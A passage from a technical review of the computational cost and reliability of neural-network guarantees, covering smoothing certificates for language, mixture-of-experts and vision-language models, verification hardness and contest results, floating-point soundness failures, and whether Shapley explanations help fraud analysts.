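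The condition is often too strict to certify much, so RanMASK and later methods relax it to 2γΔ, where γ stands for the probability that the model still predicts a class when a changed word is visible. Setting γ to 1 is always safe. A smaller value is safe only if it holds for every text the adversary could write, but researchers usually estimate it by sampling.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published. It replaces the hidden words with synonyms, discards copies whose meaning has changed, and uses 1,000 copies per input. On average, it certified robustness to 1.6 changed words for sentences from film reviews, 3.5 for news topics and 1.2 for math problems.

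The actual guarantee is weaker than even these small numbers indicate. CluCERT first has a language model cut each text down to its most informative words, and the certificate counts changes to the shortened text. An adversary who edits the original could change which words survive the cut. The bound also does not account for the use of synonyms. Unlike a mask, which removes a word's influence on the vote, a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so a changed word can affect copies in which it is supposedly hidden.

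### Certificates for mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models are now mixtures of experts, in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CertMoE* that existing certificates fail on these models because changing a word can also change which experts process it. Their October 2026 method first certifies that the selected experts stay within a larger pool, such as 12 out of 60, after the permitted word changes. It then certifies the label for a version of the model that can use only the experts in the pools. In one test, requiring the selected experts to stay exactly the same would have left every input without a certificate.

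The tests covered three models, with 100 film-review sentences each. Each stage uses 600 masked copies, so a certificate takes about 1,200 evaluations, twice as many as RanMASK uses. The table shows how many sentences each method certified and what share of those certificates standard attacks broke.

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | RanMASK: certified | RanMASK: broken | CertMoE: certified | CertMoE: broken |
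|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion (2.7 billion) | 94 | 33% | 64 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16.0 billion (2.4 billion) | 89 | 39% | 44 | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 42.0 billion (6.6 billion) | 94 | 36% | 38 | 0% |

CertMoE's certificates are more reliable, but there are far fewer of them. On Phi-3.5-MoE, about 60 RanMASK certificates survived the attacks, compared with 38 from CertMoE. None of CertMoE's 38 certificates failed, but with a sample that small, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%.

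The estimated γ is more likely than routing to be the main reason the RanMASK certificates failed. The masking argument holds for any fixed program that turns text into a label, including a model with a router. But Wang and colleagues hid only 20% of the words, so a single changed word stays visible in about 80% of the copies. With γ equal to 1, the top class would need a lead of more than 1.6, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1. Every certificate in the table therefore depends on an estimated γ below about 0.63, and sampling can't verify that estimate for a text the adversary has not yet written. CertMoE's certificates have done better in tests, but they rely on the same kind of estimate and so are not proofs.

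### Certificates for images in a prompt

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Gaussian noise can be added to the image, but two answers rarely match word for word, so they can't be counted as votes directly. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) adds a second model, called an oracle, that sorts the answers into classes. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", a robot's possible commands, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The usual smoothing theorem then gives a certified radius for changes to the image.

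The oracle can make mistakes. If it mislabels a share ε of the answers in both directions and counts a share q as harmless, the true share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With q at 90% and ε at 5%, p is 94.4%. Seferis and colleagues conclude that using q is safe whenever ε is below one half, but this requires the oracle to misjudge harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. Suppose an oracle misses 5% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If 49% of the answers are harmless, it counts 51.6% as harmless, and with enough samples the system would certify a model that gives harmful answers more than half the time.

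Each sample is a complete written answer, so generating the usual 10,000 to 100,000 would take far too long. Seferis and colleagues calculate that two to three orders of magnitude fewer are enough, with minimal loss. For a class with 99% of the votes, reducing the samples from 100,000 to 1,000 shrinks the certified radius by 14%, but reducing them to 100 shrinks it by 41%.

The text prompt stays fixed, so the certificate does not cover a user who rephrases a harmful request. The text certificates cover changes to only a few words, and a paraphrase usually changes many more. More samples would not solve this, because certifying a 1,000-word document against changes to any 100 of its words with γ equal to 1 would require each masked copy to leave at most six words unmasked.

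## Does worst-case hardness predict the cost in practice?

Researchers who use approximate methods often cite proofs that exact answers are intractable to compute. Developers of verifiers and tree algorithms reply that the models people use are rarely the worst case. Both can be right, because a hardness theorem applies to a class of problems as a whole and doesn't establish how many of them are hard.

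A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer. Deciding whether a prediction can change within a stated distance is in NP, since checking a counterexample takes one model evaluation. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. "Quickly" and "fast" here mean in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n². Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

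No one knows of comparably short evidence that a prediction cannot change. A verifier may have to rule out an enormous number of cases, and a user checking its verdict may have to go through them all. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require the tools in their contest to supply checkable proofs for these verdicts.

### From a logic formula to a network

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete when the property consists of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. The proof of NP-hardness turns a formula from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

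With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron can check this clause:

max(0, C − A − B)

The neuron outputs 1 if A and B are false and C is true, the only combination that makes the clause false, and 0 otherwise. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these neurons' outputs over all clauses, so that it equals 1 only when every clause holds.

The network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so a second output, y₂, has to exclude those values. It adds up the following expression for every variable:

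max(0, A) − 2 × max(0, A − 0.5)

This is 0 when A is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that could quickly determine whether such an input exists for every network could also solve 3-SAT quickly, even though a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible true/false assignments.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used a similar construction to make 100 problems for the contest, half of them from formulas with a solution. The formulas had 2 to 100 variables. Four tools solved every problem, with about 100 seconds for each. NNV found all 50 solutions but completed none of the 50 proofs that no solution exists. PyRAT completed 39 of those proofs.

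These results show that even a network built from an NP-complete problem can be easy to verify at a moderate size. Random formulas with 100 variables are also easy for modern logic solvers. The results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns how running time grows as formulas get larger.

### Which Shapley values are hard

The difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on the model, the output and how the method fills in absent features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of filling them in. Baseline Shapley values use a single reference row. Interventional values average over a background distribution, regardless of the present features' values. Conditional values average only over cases that match the present features.

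Baseline and interventional values take polynomial time to compute for linear regression, single decision trees and tree ensembles that output a number. This holds even if the background is a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that can represent dependencies between features, instead of a list of rows. Conditional values for the same models also take polynomial time if the features are independent, but computing them is NP-hard when the background is an ordinary dataset.

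Tree ensembles that output a class are hard to explain under all three definitions. When the output is a numerical score that sums the trees' outputs, a program can compute Shapley values for each tree separately and add them up. This doesn't work for a class, because the class depends on whether the total passes a threshold. For example, each tree could check one clause of a logic formula, and the vote could check whether all the clauses hold. A bank can avoid the problem by explaining the score instead of the decision to approve or refuse.

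Marzouk and colleagues also prove hardness for several kinds of neural network, in some cases even with a single reference row. The theorems match practice well here, since fast algorithms such as TreeSHAP compute exact scores for trees, but nobody has a general algorithm that is both fast and exact for neural networks.

However, the theorems describe how computation grows with the number of features, and some explanations use few features. When photographs are divided into 16 patches, as in the earlier test of sampling methods, computing exact Shapley values is practical for an occasional audit but not for a million inputs.

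### One prediction or an average

Sufficient reasons can be easier to find for a model's overall behavior than for a single prediction. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues compare the search for two kinds of minimal probabilistic sufficient reason. A local set of features must reach the required probability δ for one input, and a global set must reach it on average over all inputs.

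Under the earlier fraud rule, which flags online payments with any warning sign, fixing online status made the outcome of one payment less certain, but on average it makes outcomes more certain. Two payments picked at random have the same outcome 51% of the time. This rises to 89% if the second is picked at random from payments with the same online status as the first.

Fixing another feature cannot lower this average, because it splits the payments into groups that are at least as uniform as before. The greedy algorithm therefore finds a minimal global explanation. It can fail for a single prediction, for which finding a minimal explanation is NP-hard even when the model is a decision tree.

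For neural networks and tree ensembles, Bassan and colleagues prove the polynomial-time result only when the averages run over a fixed dataset. This condition can make the explanation trivial. If the dataset records income to the dollar, each applicant may have a unique income. Fixing income then leaves only that applicant to average over, so income alone counts as an explanation of every decision. A global explanation also doesn't show a refused applicant what decided their own case.

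Finding the smallest explanation is harder than finding a minimal one. For global explanations over a fixed dataset, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an explanation within a constant factor of the smallest size. Bassan and colleagues prove that no such approximation is possible for local explanations, even under very simple assumptions.

### Why parameter counts mislead

The contest results don't show the large increase in difficulty with network size that we would expect from worst-case hardness. The table gives the number of problems that α,β-CROWN and PyRAT solved.

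| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
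| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

PyRAT proved 15 properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but none of a network with only 275 parameters. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the time limit averaged 20 minutes for each VGG-16 problem, about 27 seconds for each drone problem and 100 seconds for each transformer problem. The transformer set also excluded images that simple bounds could easily certify. Still, these differences are unlikely to hide a strong effect of size when the largest network has about 500,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

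The input region matters more. A ReLU neuron needs no splitting if its sum z keeps the same sign throughout the region. Suppose z equals z₀ at the original input, and every input can move by up to r. The sign cannot change as long as

|z₀| > r × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

A neuron with z₀ = 3 and weights that add up to 10 is therefore decided for any r below 0.3. Only undecided neurons multiply the number of cases, and they can be a small fraction of the total. In some VGG-16 problems, only one pixel changes. In another set, a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimeter, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. The drone problems instead cover large parts of the range of possible positions and speeds.

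Architecture affects the cost because some layers are harder to bound than others. In a transformer's attention layers, a verifier has to bound products of input-dependent quantities as well as the usual nonlinear steps.

Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University contributed a set of networks that they had rewritten to be harder to verify without changing their outputs. Their tool, ReluSplitter, turns settled neurons into undecided ones. Suppose a neuron's sum z ranges from 1 to 3, so that the neuron simply outputs z. The expression

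2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its neurons can change state. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in this set, while PyRAT solved 94.

### Certified training and the cases that time out

Training can make verification easier, but many hard cases remain. Konstantin Kaulen, who built SuperSimple, trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make them certifiable. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each pixel value could change by the stated number of brightness levels out of 255.

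| Dataset | Permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Correct and certified | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 level | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
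| TinyImageNet | 1 level | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 problems, 2,994 (5%) remained unsolved. These used about 35 days of machine time, or 50 seconds per image when averaged over every image in the test. At that rate, timeouts alone would take more than a year and a half of machine time in a job with a million inputs.

The wide CIFAR-10 network had far more timeouts when each pixel could change by 2 levels than when each could change by 8, although the 8-level region is larger. Kaulen had trained a separate network for each region. Training for the larger region made the network much easier to verify but lowered accuracy by almost 28 points.

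The timeouts also leave it unclear which network is more robust at 2 levels. If each network classified all its unsolved images correctly, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the standard network's from 66.0% to 72.6%.

These results support a limited version of the hardness argument. Most images were solvable within the time limit, so the worst case is a poor estimate of typical running time. But hard cases occurred among ordinary test images, not just specially constructed formulas, and they make the total running time difficult to control.

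### The limits of sharing proofs

A verifier could save time by reusing part of one proof in another. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) tests this for many related questions about the same image, such as whether changing different sets of pixels could alter the prediction. It does not test sharing between images.

The method first proves one case and records the range of every neuron at an intermediate layer. It then creates a template by widening these ranges as far as it can while the remaining layers still guarantee the prediction. If a later case's ranges fit inside the template, the verifier can stop at that layer.

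Suppose a network has seven layers, the template is at layer 3, and 80% of cases fit it. The verifier skips four sevenths of the work for those cases, or 46% of the total. This would make it about 1.8 times as fast if creating and checking templates took no time. If these steps add 10% to the original time, more than 17.5% of cases have to fit for the method to save time.

Das and colleagues ran 750,000 queries on each network. An existing method that always places templates at the same layers was 1.01 to 1.91 times as fast as verification without templates where reuse worked, and up to 14% slower where it didn't. They explain the difference by counting jointly stable neurons, which are settled in all or most of the cases. A template has to leave a neuron undecided if any case it covers does. When different cases leave different neurons undecided, a template wide enough to cover them is usually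 too loose to prove anything.

Training made a large difference here too. Almost 99% of cases fit a template on one digit classifier trained to resist changes to a small patch when Das and colleagues chose the layers automatically, but none did on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Their improved method, FastCert, was at most 2.1 times as fast as verification without templates, so sharing does not remove the need to design or train networks for verification. Different images probably have even less in common than different changes to one image.

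### Sampling costs that researchers predicted in advance

The cost of sampling is easier to predict because it depends mainly on how close the answer is to a threshold. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, derive a lower bound on the number of trials needed to establish a claim. If the method may wrongly accept a false claim with probability at most α, it needs on average at least

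ln(1/α) / D*

trials. D* measures how much information one trial gives, on average, for telling the real model apart from the most similar model for which the claim is false. If no experiment of the permitted kind can distinguish the two, D* is zero and no number of trials is enough.

Suppose the claim is that an event has a probability above t, and its true probability is p. The most similar case in which the claim is false has a probability of exactly t, so

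D* = p ln(p/t) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − t))

For small gaps, this is close to (p − t)² / [2t(1 − t)]. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many trials. This follows from the square-root rule for sampling, because the typical error has to be smaller than the gap. With a threshold of 90% and α of 5%, the minimum average number of trials is:

| True probability | Gap to the threshold | Minimum average number of trials |
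|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 points | 179 |
| 92% | 2 points | 1,265 |
| 91% | 1 point | 5,229 |
| 90.1% | 0.1 points | about 538,000 |

The same bound applies to the votes in randomized smoothing, so the earlier betting example took far more votes when the top class's probability was closer to the threshold.

He and colleagues tested their predictions on seven language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that a small set of attention heads carries the information needed for a task, such as recalling a country's capital. In each trial, they replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from a different prompt and checked whether the model switched to the other prompt's answer. The claim was true if the model switched more often than a stated threshold. Such claims describe a model's behavior over many prompts rather than explain a single prediction.

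Before the final tests, the researchers estimated each success rate in a pilot study, simulated 400 audits from the estimates, and registered a predicted range for the number of trials. They audited 223 claims and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each. The number of trials fell within the registered range for 89% of the certified claims, although the ranges were designed to contain only 80% of outcomes.

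Model size was a poor predictor of the number of trials here as well. One claim about a model with 0.36 billion parameters took 14,093 trials because the success rate, about 90.7%, was close to the 90% threshold. A claim about the largest model, with the same threshold and a success rate of about 93.8%, took only 777 trials, though each trial takes more computation on the larger model.

The pilot for predicting the amount of computation took about 1.5 million trials, more than four times as many as the certificates themselves, although it saved computation by reusing stored activations. Finding the sets of heads took another 6.5 million trials. This approach makes more sense when one pilot can serve many similar audits.

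Sampling also has hard cases. In a separate study of ten training runs of a smaller model, He and colleagues found that the hardest 1% of claims accounted for 54% of the total minimum computational cost. An operator can cap the number of trials, just as they can set a time limit for a verifier, but then some true claims will remain unproved.

Sampling also doesn't avoid the growth in combinations if the claim covers all of them. One successful set is enough to show that some small set of heads is sufficient, but showing that no pair is sufficient took 331,200 trials for a model with 576 heads, two for each pair. At the same rate, ruling out every set of three would take about 63 million trials.

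### Measurements that would settle the question

The contest can't measure how often verification is hard in practice, because its designers choose problems that distinguish good tools from bad ones. A better test would be to run a verifier with a long time limit on a random sample of inputs to a deployed model, then publish the full distribution of times, including the share left unsolved, which matters most and which an average over the solved cases would omit.

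Researchers would then need to repeat the test on networks of increasing size, with the same training method, input region and approximate accuracy. Worst-case hardness would be a good guide to solving time in practice if the time needed to solve 99% of inputs doubled with every fixed increase in network size, and a poor one if that time grew in proportion to a small power of the size. Kaulen's results allow a comparison of only two network sizes, and they are mixed. Widening the network more than doubled the share of unsolved CIFAR-10 images for perturbations of 2 levels, but left it unchanged for perturbations of 8 levels.

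Verification researchers could also register predictions of computing time before they run their tools, as He and colleagues did. They could start with the number of neurons still undecided after a first pass of CROWN and the gap its bounds leave. Das and colleagues already make a simpler prediction with FastCert, which uses 200 trial queries per image to decide whether templates will save time. In cases where templates would not save time, this check reduced the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%. If similar pilots could predict the time for complete proofs, a bank could estimate the total computing time before committing to a million of them, and send the inputs likely to time out to a sampling method instead.

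## Are the guarantees worth their cost?

Even if a bank could predict how much computation a million proofs would take, it would still have to decide whether they were worth running. Critics doubt that an exact proof covers the network a company actually runs, that a guarantee that holds on average protects everyone who relies on it, and that people benefit from what the guarantees cover.

### Floating-point arithmetic

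Most verifiers prove facts about an ideal network that calculates with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds the results of most operations. The common 64-bit format, for example, can store every whole number up to 2^53, but only the even ones just above that.

Suppose a neuron adds 2^53, 1 and −2^53. The correct answer is 1. A computer that adds the numbers in this order rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53 and gets 0, but adding the two large numbers first gives 1. The order varies with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and on some systems it changes from run to run.

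Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this. They took a digit classifier and added neurons that compute similar sums, so that the network works normally when the sums give one result and misclassifies nearly everything when they give another. Running in PyTorch on a GPU, one of these networks classified 0.11% of test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

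They then tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. All eight issued false certificates for a network that misbehaves at a different numerical precision than the verifier used. All eight also failed on a network that misbehaves only when the computer adds the numbers in a rare order, although that order did not occur in any of the eight computing setups they tried.

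An attacker has to plant these neurons, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce one that adds and subtracts 2^53. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are tiny and matter mainly for inputs very close to the decision boundary. The danger is therefore greatest when a company buys a network from a supplier it has no reason to trust.

A verifier's bounds would cover the deployed network if the verifier and the network used the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. The company would have to fix its hardware, software and batch size in advance, and Szász and colleagues do not offer a tool that would then match the verifier's calculations to the network's. If the order of operations can vary, they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

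### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 contest

Software bugs are a more ordinary risk. In the regular track of the 2026 verification contest, the organizers penalized eight of the 13 tools for verdicts that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such verdicts, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN had one, on problems its own team designed to expose unsound tools.

These penalty counts combine two very different faults. A tool may claim a proof where a counterexample exists, which gives its user a false certificate, or it may report a violation without a valid counterexample, which only leaves the user without a certificate. Agate, an unfinished tool with 955 penalties, probably committed the second fault in most cases, because it never supplied a valid counterexample to any problem. The totals from Ladner and colleagues do not separate the two faults for NeuralSAT.

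The penalized verdicts made up 3.4% of NeuralSAT's answers and 0.03% of α,β-CROWN's. Randomized smoothing usually has a stated error of 0.1%, so an exact method with faulty software could be less reliable than a sampling method with sound software. However, smoothing software can also have bugs, and the contest does not test it.

Rounding also made it harder to judge the tools. In earlier contests, the organizers accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated constraints, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn a proof only if it exactly met every constraint when the organizers ran the network themselves.

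### A certifier with its own proof

One way to rule out bugs is to prove the certifier correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) do this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* for networks whose certificates come from a Lipschitz constant. They were motivated partly by the flaws they found in the GloRo code.

One flaw came from a safeguard against dividing by zero. The code adds 10^−9 to the divisor, which makes the estimated Lipschitz constant far too small for a layer with tiny weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which barely affects what the network computes. Of the 10,000 test images, 8,682 then received a certificate that an attack proved false. Another flaw made the code certify any input that gave every class the same score, even though such an input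 lies on the decision boundary.

The researchers wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs that code meets its specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. It also approaches each layer's constant from above, so stopping early can only make the certified radius too small. It computes the constants once for each network, then takes about 8 milliseconds to certify each output, or 2.2 hours for a million.

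| Dataset | Radius | Time to compute the constants | Correct and certified, with proof | Correct and certified, GloRo code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.40% | 95.41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 79.54% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 19 hours | 35.95% | 36.17% |

Both columns of results refer to the same networks, so proving the certifier correct barely reduces coverage. Coverage falls far more because the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that neurons usually add to their sums). The best unverified method that Tobler and colleagues cite reaches 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius.

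The proof also covers only the certifier. It assumes that the network calculates with real numbers, so the problem that Szász and colleagues identified remains.

### Who bears the failures of an average guarantee

In the earlier example of an average guarantee, a bank's certificates failed only for the self-employed, who made up a tenth of applicants and held worthless certificates half the time. The overall failure rate of 5% would not reveal this. If the self-employed share grew to 30%, the overall rate would rise to 15% and break the guarantee. Even without such a change, an attacker could get a worthless certificate half the time by applying only as a self-employed person. Proxy certificates have the same weakness.

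The bank can correct a problem it knows about by calibrating each group separately. About 1,000 held-out applicants per group would usually keep the true failure rate within about a percentage point of the target. If measuring each applicant takes 10,000 evaluations, calibrating 50 groups would take 500 million, compared with 10 billion to certify a million applicants individually. But the self-employed would need a larger safety margin, so they would receive fewer or smaller certificates. The bank also has to define the groups in advance, and an attacker can look for a weak group it never considered.

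Supporters of average guarantees reply that a certificate protects nobody if it takes too much computation to use. The ImageNet results for proxy certificates show how strong this argument can be. Suppose an operator has a million images and can run 51 million evaluations, plus another million to set the proxy's threshold. The proxy would approve about 561,000 images. With a 5% target, an adversary who altered every image could, on average, change the prediction and keep the proxy's approval on at most 50,000 of them. Full smoothing takes 2,000 evaluations per image, so the same 51 million would cover only 25,500 images and leave the other 974,500 unprotected. It would certify about 17,900 of the 25,500.

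This argument applies well to a content filter that has to act on every image and can tolerate some errors, for example by sending the images it does not approve to a human reviewer. It is weaker for an audit, because an auditor who only needs to know what share of the images is robust can run the full certificate on 1,000 random ones. That takes two million evaluations and estimates the share to within about three percentage points.

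Average guarantees also don't much help someone who needs to rely on a particular decision, because nobody can tell which certificates are bad.

### Certified robustness and security

A robustness certificate guarantees that a model's answer stays the same for any change to the input within a certified radius, but not that the answer is correct. For example, a model that rejects every applicant has an unlimited certified radius, because no change to an application can alter its answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people easily forget this distinction, and that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

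Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign until a classifier reads it as a speed limit sign, then pushes it well past the decision boundary. The altered photograph can then receive its own certificate, so a certificate alone doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the image. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate reliably signals that something may need attention.

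They also warn that certificates can help an attacker who can see them. A radius of 0.5 means that no smaller change to the input will alter the prediction, so the attacker can try only larger changes. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

An attacker can also make a change that is large by the certificate's measure of distance but small to a person. For example, if a black line one pixel wide and 32 pixels tall on a white background moves one pixel to the side, 64 pixels switch between black and white, a straight-line distance of 8. Few people would notice the change, but image certificates typically cover distances of 2 or less. Other attacks, such as planting a backdoor during training or stealing the model, do not involve small changes to an input.

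Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other defenses, which would make certification "security theater". They consider the replies that partial protection is better than none and that the methods are still meant for specialists who understand their limits. They accept that a certificate can improve security, but answer that the people who depend on these systems often aren't specialists. Their argument rests on how people are likely to behave, but they don't present a study of how users understand certificates and instead call for such studies.

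Defenders can make a stronger reply, because a certificate for the received photograph can also cover the original. If the received photograph has a certified radius of 0.5, every image within that distance gets the same prediction, including the original if the attacker moved it by less than 0.5. An attacker with that limit therefore cannot have changed the prediction. In the stop sign example, the attacker must have moved the photograph farther than its certified radius.

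Certificates on labeled test images also give an upper bound on the error rate under attack. Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified and certified 81.7% of images at a radius of 0.14. An attacker limited to that distance could therefore raise the network's error rate on similar images from 7.3% to at most 18.3%.

Cullen and colleagues agree that the prediction cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified distance. The guarantee's value therefore depends on whether anyone knows the attacker's limit. An attacker who uploads photographs to a website has no reason to stay within any limit, but engineers can often state how far an aircraft sensor's reading may be from the true value.

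Aviation tests can also specify the correct answer instead of just requiring a stable one. For example, one ACAS Xu property forbids the network from advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The objection is therefore much weaker for aviation systems than for image classifiers on the open internet.

### What an exact Shapley value leaves open

Similarly, an exact explanation may not be the one the user needs. There is a formal argument that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features first, and evidence that they can fail to show how a model would respond to a change.

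In the loan example, income and debt both have a Shapley value of −10, but another thousand dollars of income would raise the refused applicant's score by 1, while paying off a thousand dollars of debt would raise it by 2. The Shapley values compare the applicant with the reference applicant, not with a slightly different version of the same applicant.

Two models can give an applicant the same Shapley values but respond differently to a small change in income. Suppose a model uses only income and gives a score of 40 at an income of 40 and a score of 50 at an income of 50. With an income of 50 as the reference, income has a Shapley value of −10 for an applicant with an income of 40, whatever the model does at other incomes. The score might rise steadily between the two points, or it might fall to 35 at an income of 42 before rising. A raise from 40 to 42 would help the applicant in the first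 case and hurt them in the second.

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim generalized this kind of example in 2024. They considered methods that are complete, meaning that the feature values add up to the difference from the reference output, and linear, meaning that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any sufficiently flexible class of models, such a method can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to a change in a feature. This affects people who use explanations to find out how to reverse a decision or whether a model relies on a misleading feature.

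The theorem doesn't show how often explanations mislead in practice, since real models may behave more regularly than the ones in the proof. It also doesn't apply to sufficient reasons, which guarantee that the prediction stays the same when the features outside the explanation change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model to find out. In the example, this takes one evaluation at an income of 42, so the more useful answer can also require less computation than an exact Shapley value.

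### An audit with fraud analysts

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested whether Shapley explanations help people make decisions. They recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit risk, income and maternal health. The models were logistic regression and LightGBM, a tree-based method.

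For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the applicant's or customer's data. In most cases they also saw a bar chart of the four most important features, with short written reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was risky, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The researchers randomly varied how the explanation method filled in absent features, kept the screen otherwise identical, and included cases with no explanation for comparison.

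In the table, an accuracy figure above 1 means the odds of a correct decision were better than with no explanation, and a confidence figure above 1 means the same for the odds of a higher confidence rating. Clarity scores are relative to the average explanation. A trained network produced all the explanations, and the last column shows how often its top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run.

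| How the method fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Random values within each feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Random background rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Separate random draws for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Background rows similar to the case | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
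| Altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Background rows with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

None of the explanations reliably improved accuracy, but several made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The two versions that raised confidence most also had the least accurate explanations, so participants evidently did not notice the errors.

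Standard measures of explanation quality, such as how quickly the model became uncertain as the top-ranked features were removed, did not predict what people found useful. Better scores were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which many researchers assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence.

The study is too small to rule out a benefit. If participants were right 80% of the time without explanations, the uncertainty around the best accuracy figure, 1.19, means they could be right anywhere from roughly 76% to 87% of the time with them. Only five participants reviewed fraud for a living. The study also did not compare exact and approximate versions of the same explanation, so it can't directly show whether exactness is worth the extra computation. But if explanations do not help analysts decide, making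 them more exact is unlikely to change that.

Explanations have other uses that this experiment did not test. A lender may have to give an applicant reasons for a refusal, and a wrong reason can harm the applicant even if it has no effect on the analyst. An engineer may also need an explanation to find a fault in a model.

### What organizations run in production

Fraud detection has millisecond time limits, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used amortised explainers and left out some kinds of Shapley value that take too long to compute. They ran part of the study in a test copy of a real fraud-review system.

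In 2021, Amazon's explanation service took about half a second per credit record, which was fast enough for an overnight report but too slow for approving a card payment.

Exact answers are sometimes possible even under a tight time limit. Half of the models in the audit were tree ensembles. For these, Woodelf takes only microseconds per explanation when it processes many rows together. A company with such a model could therefore compute exact values under one common definition and avoid the errors of an amortised explainer.

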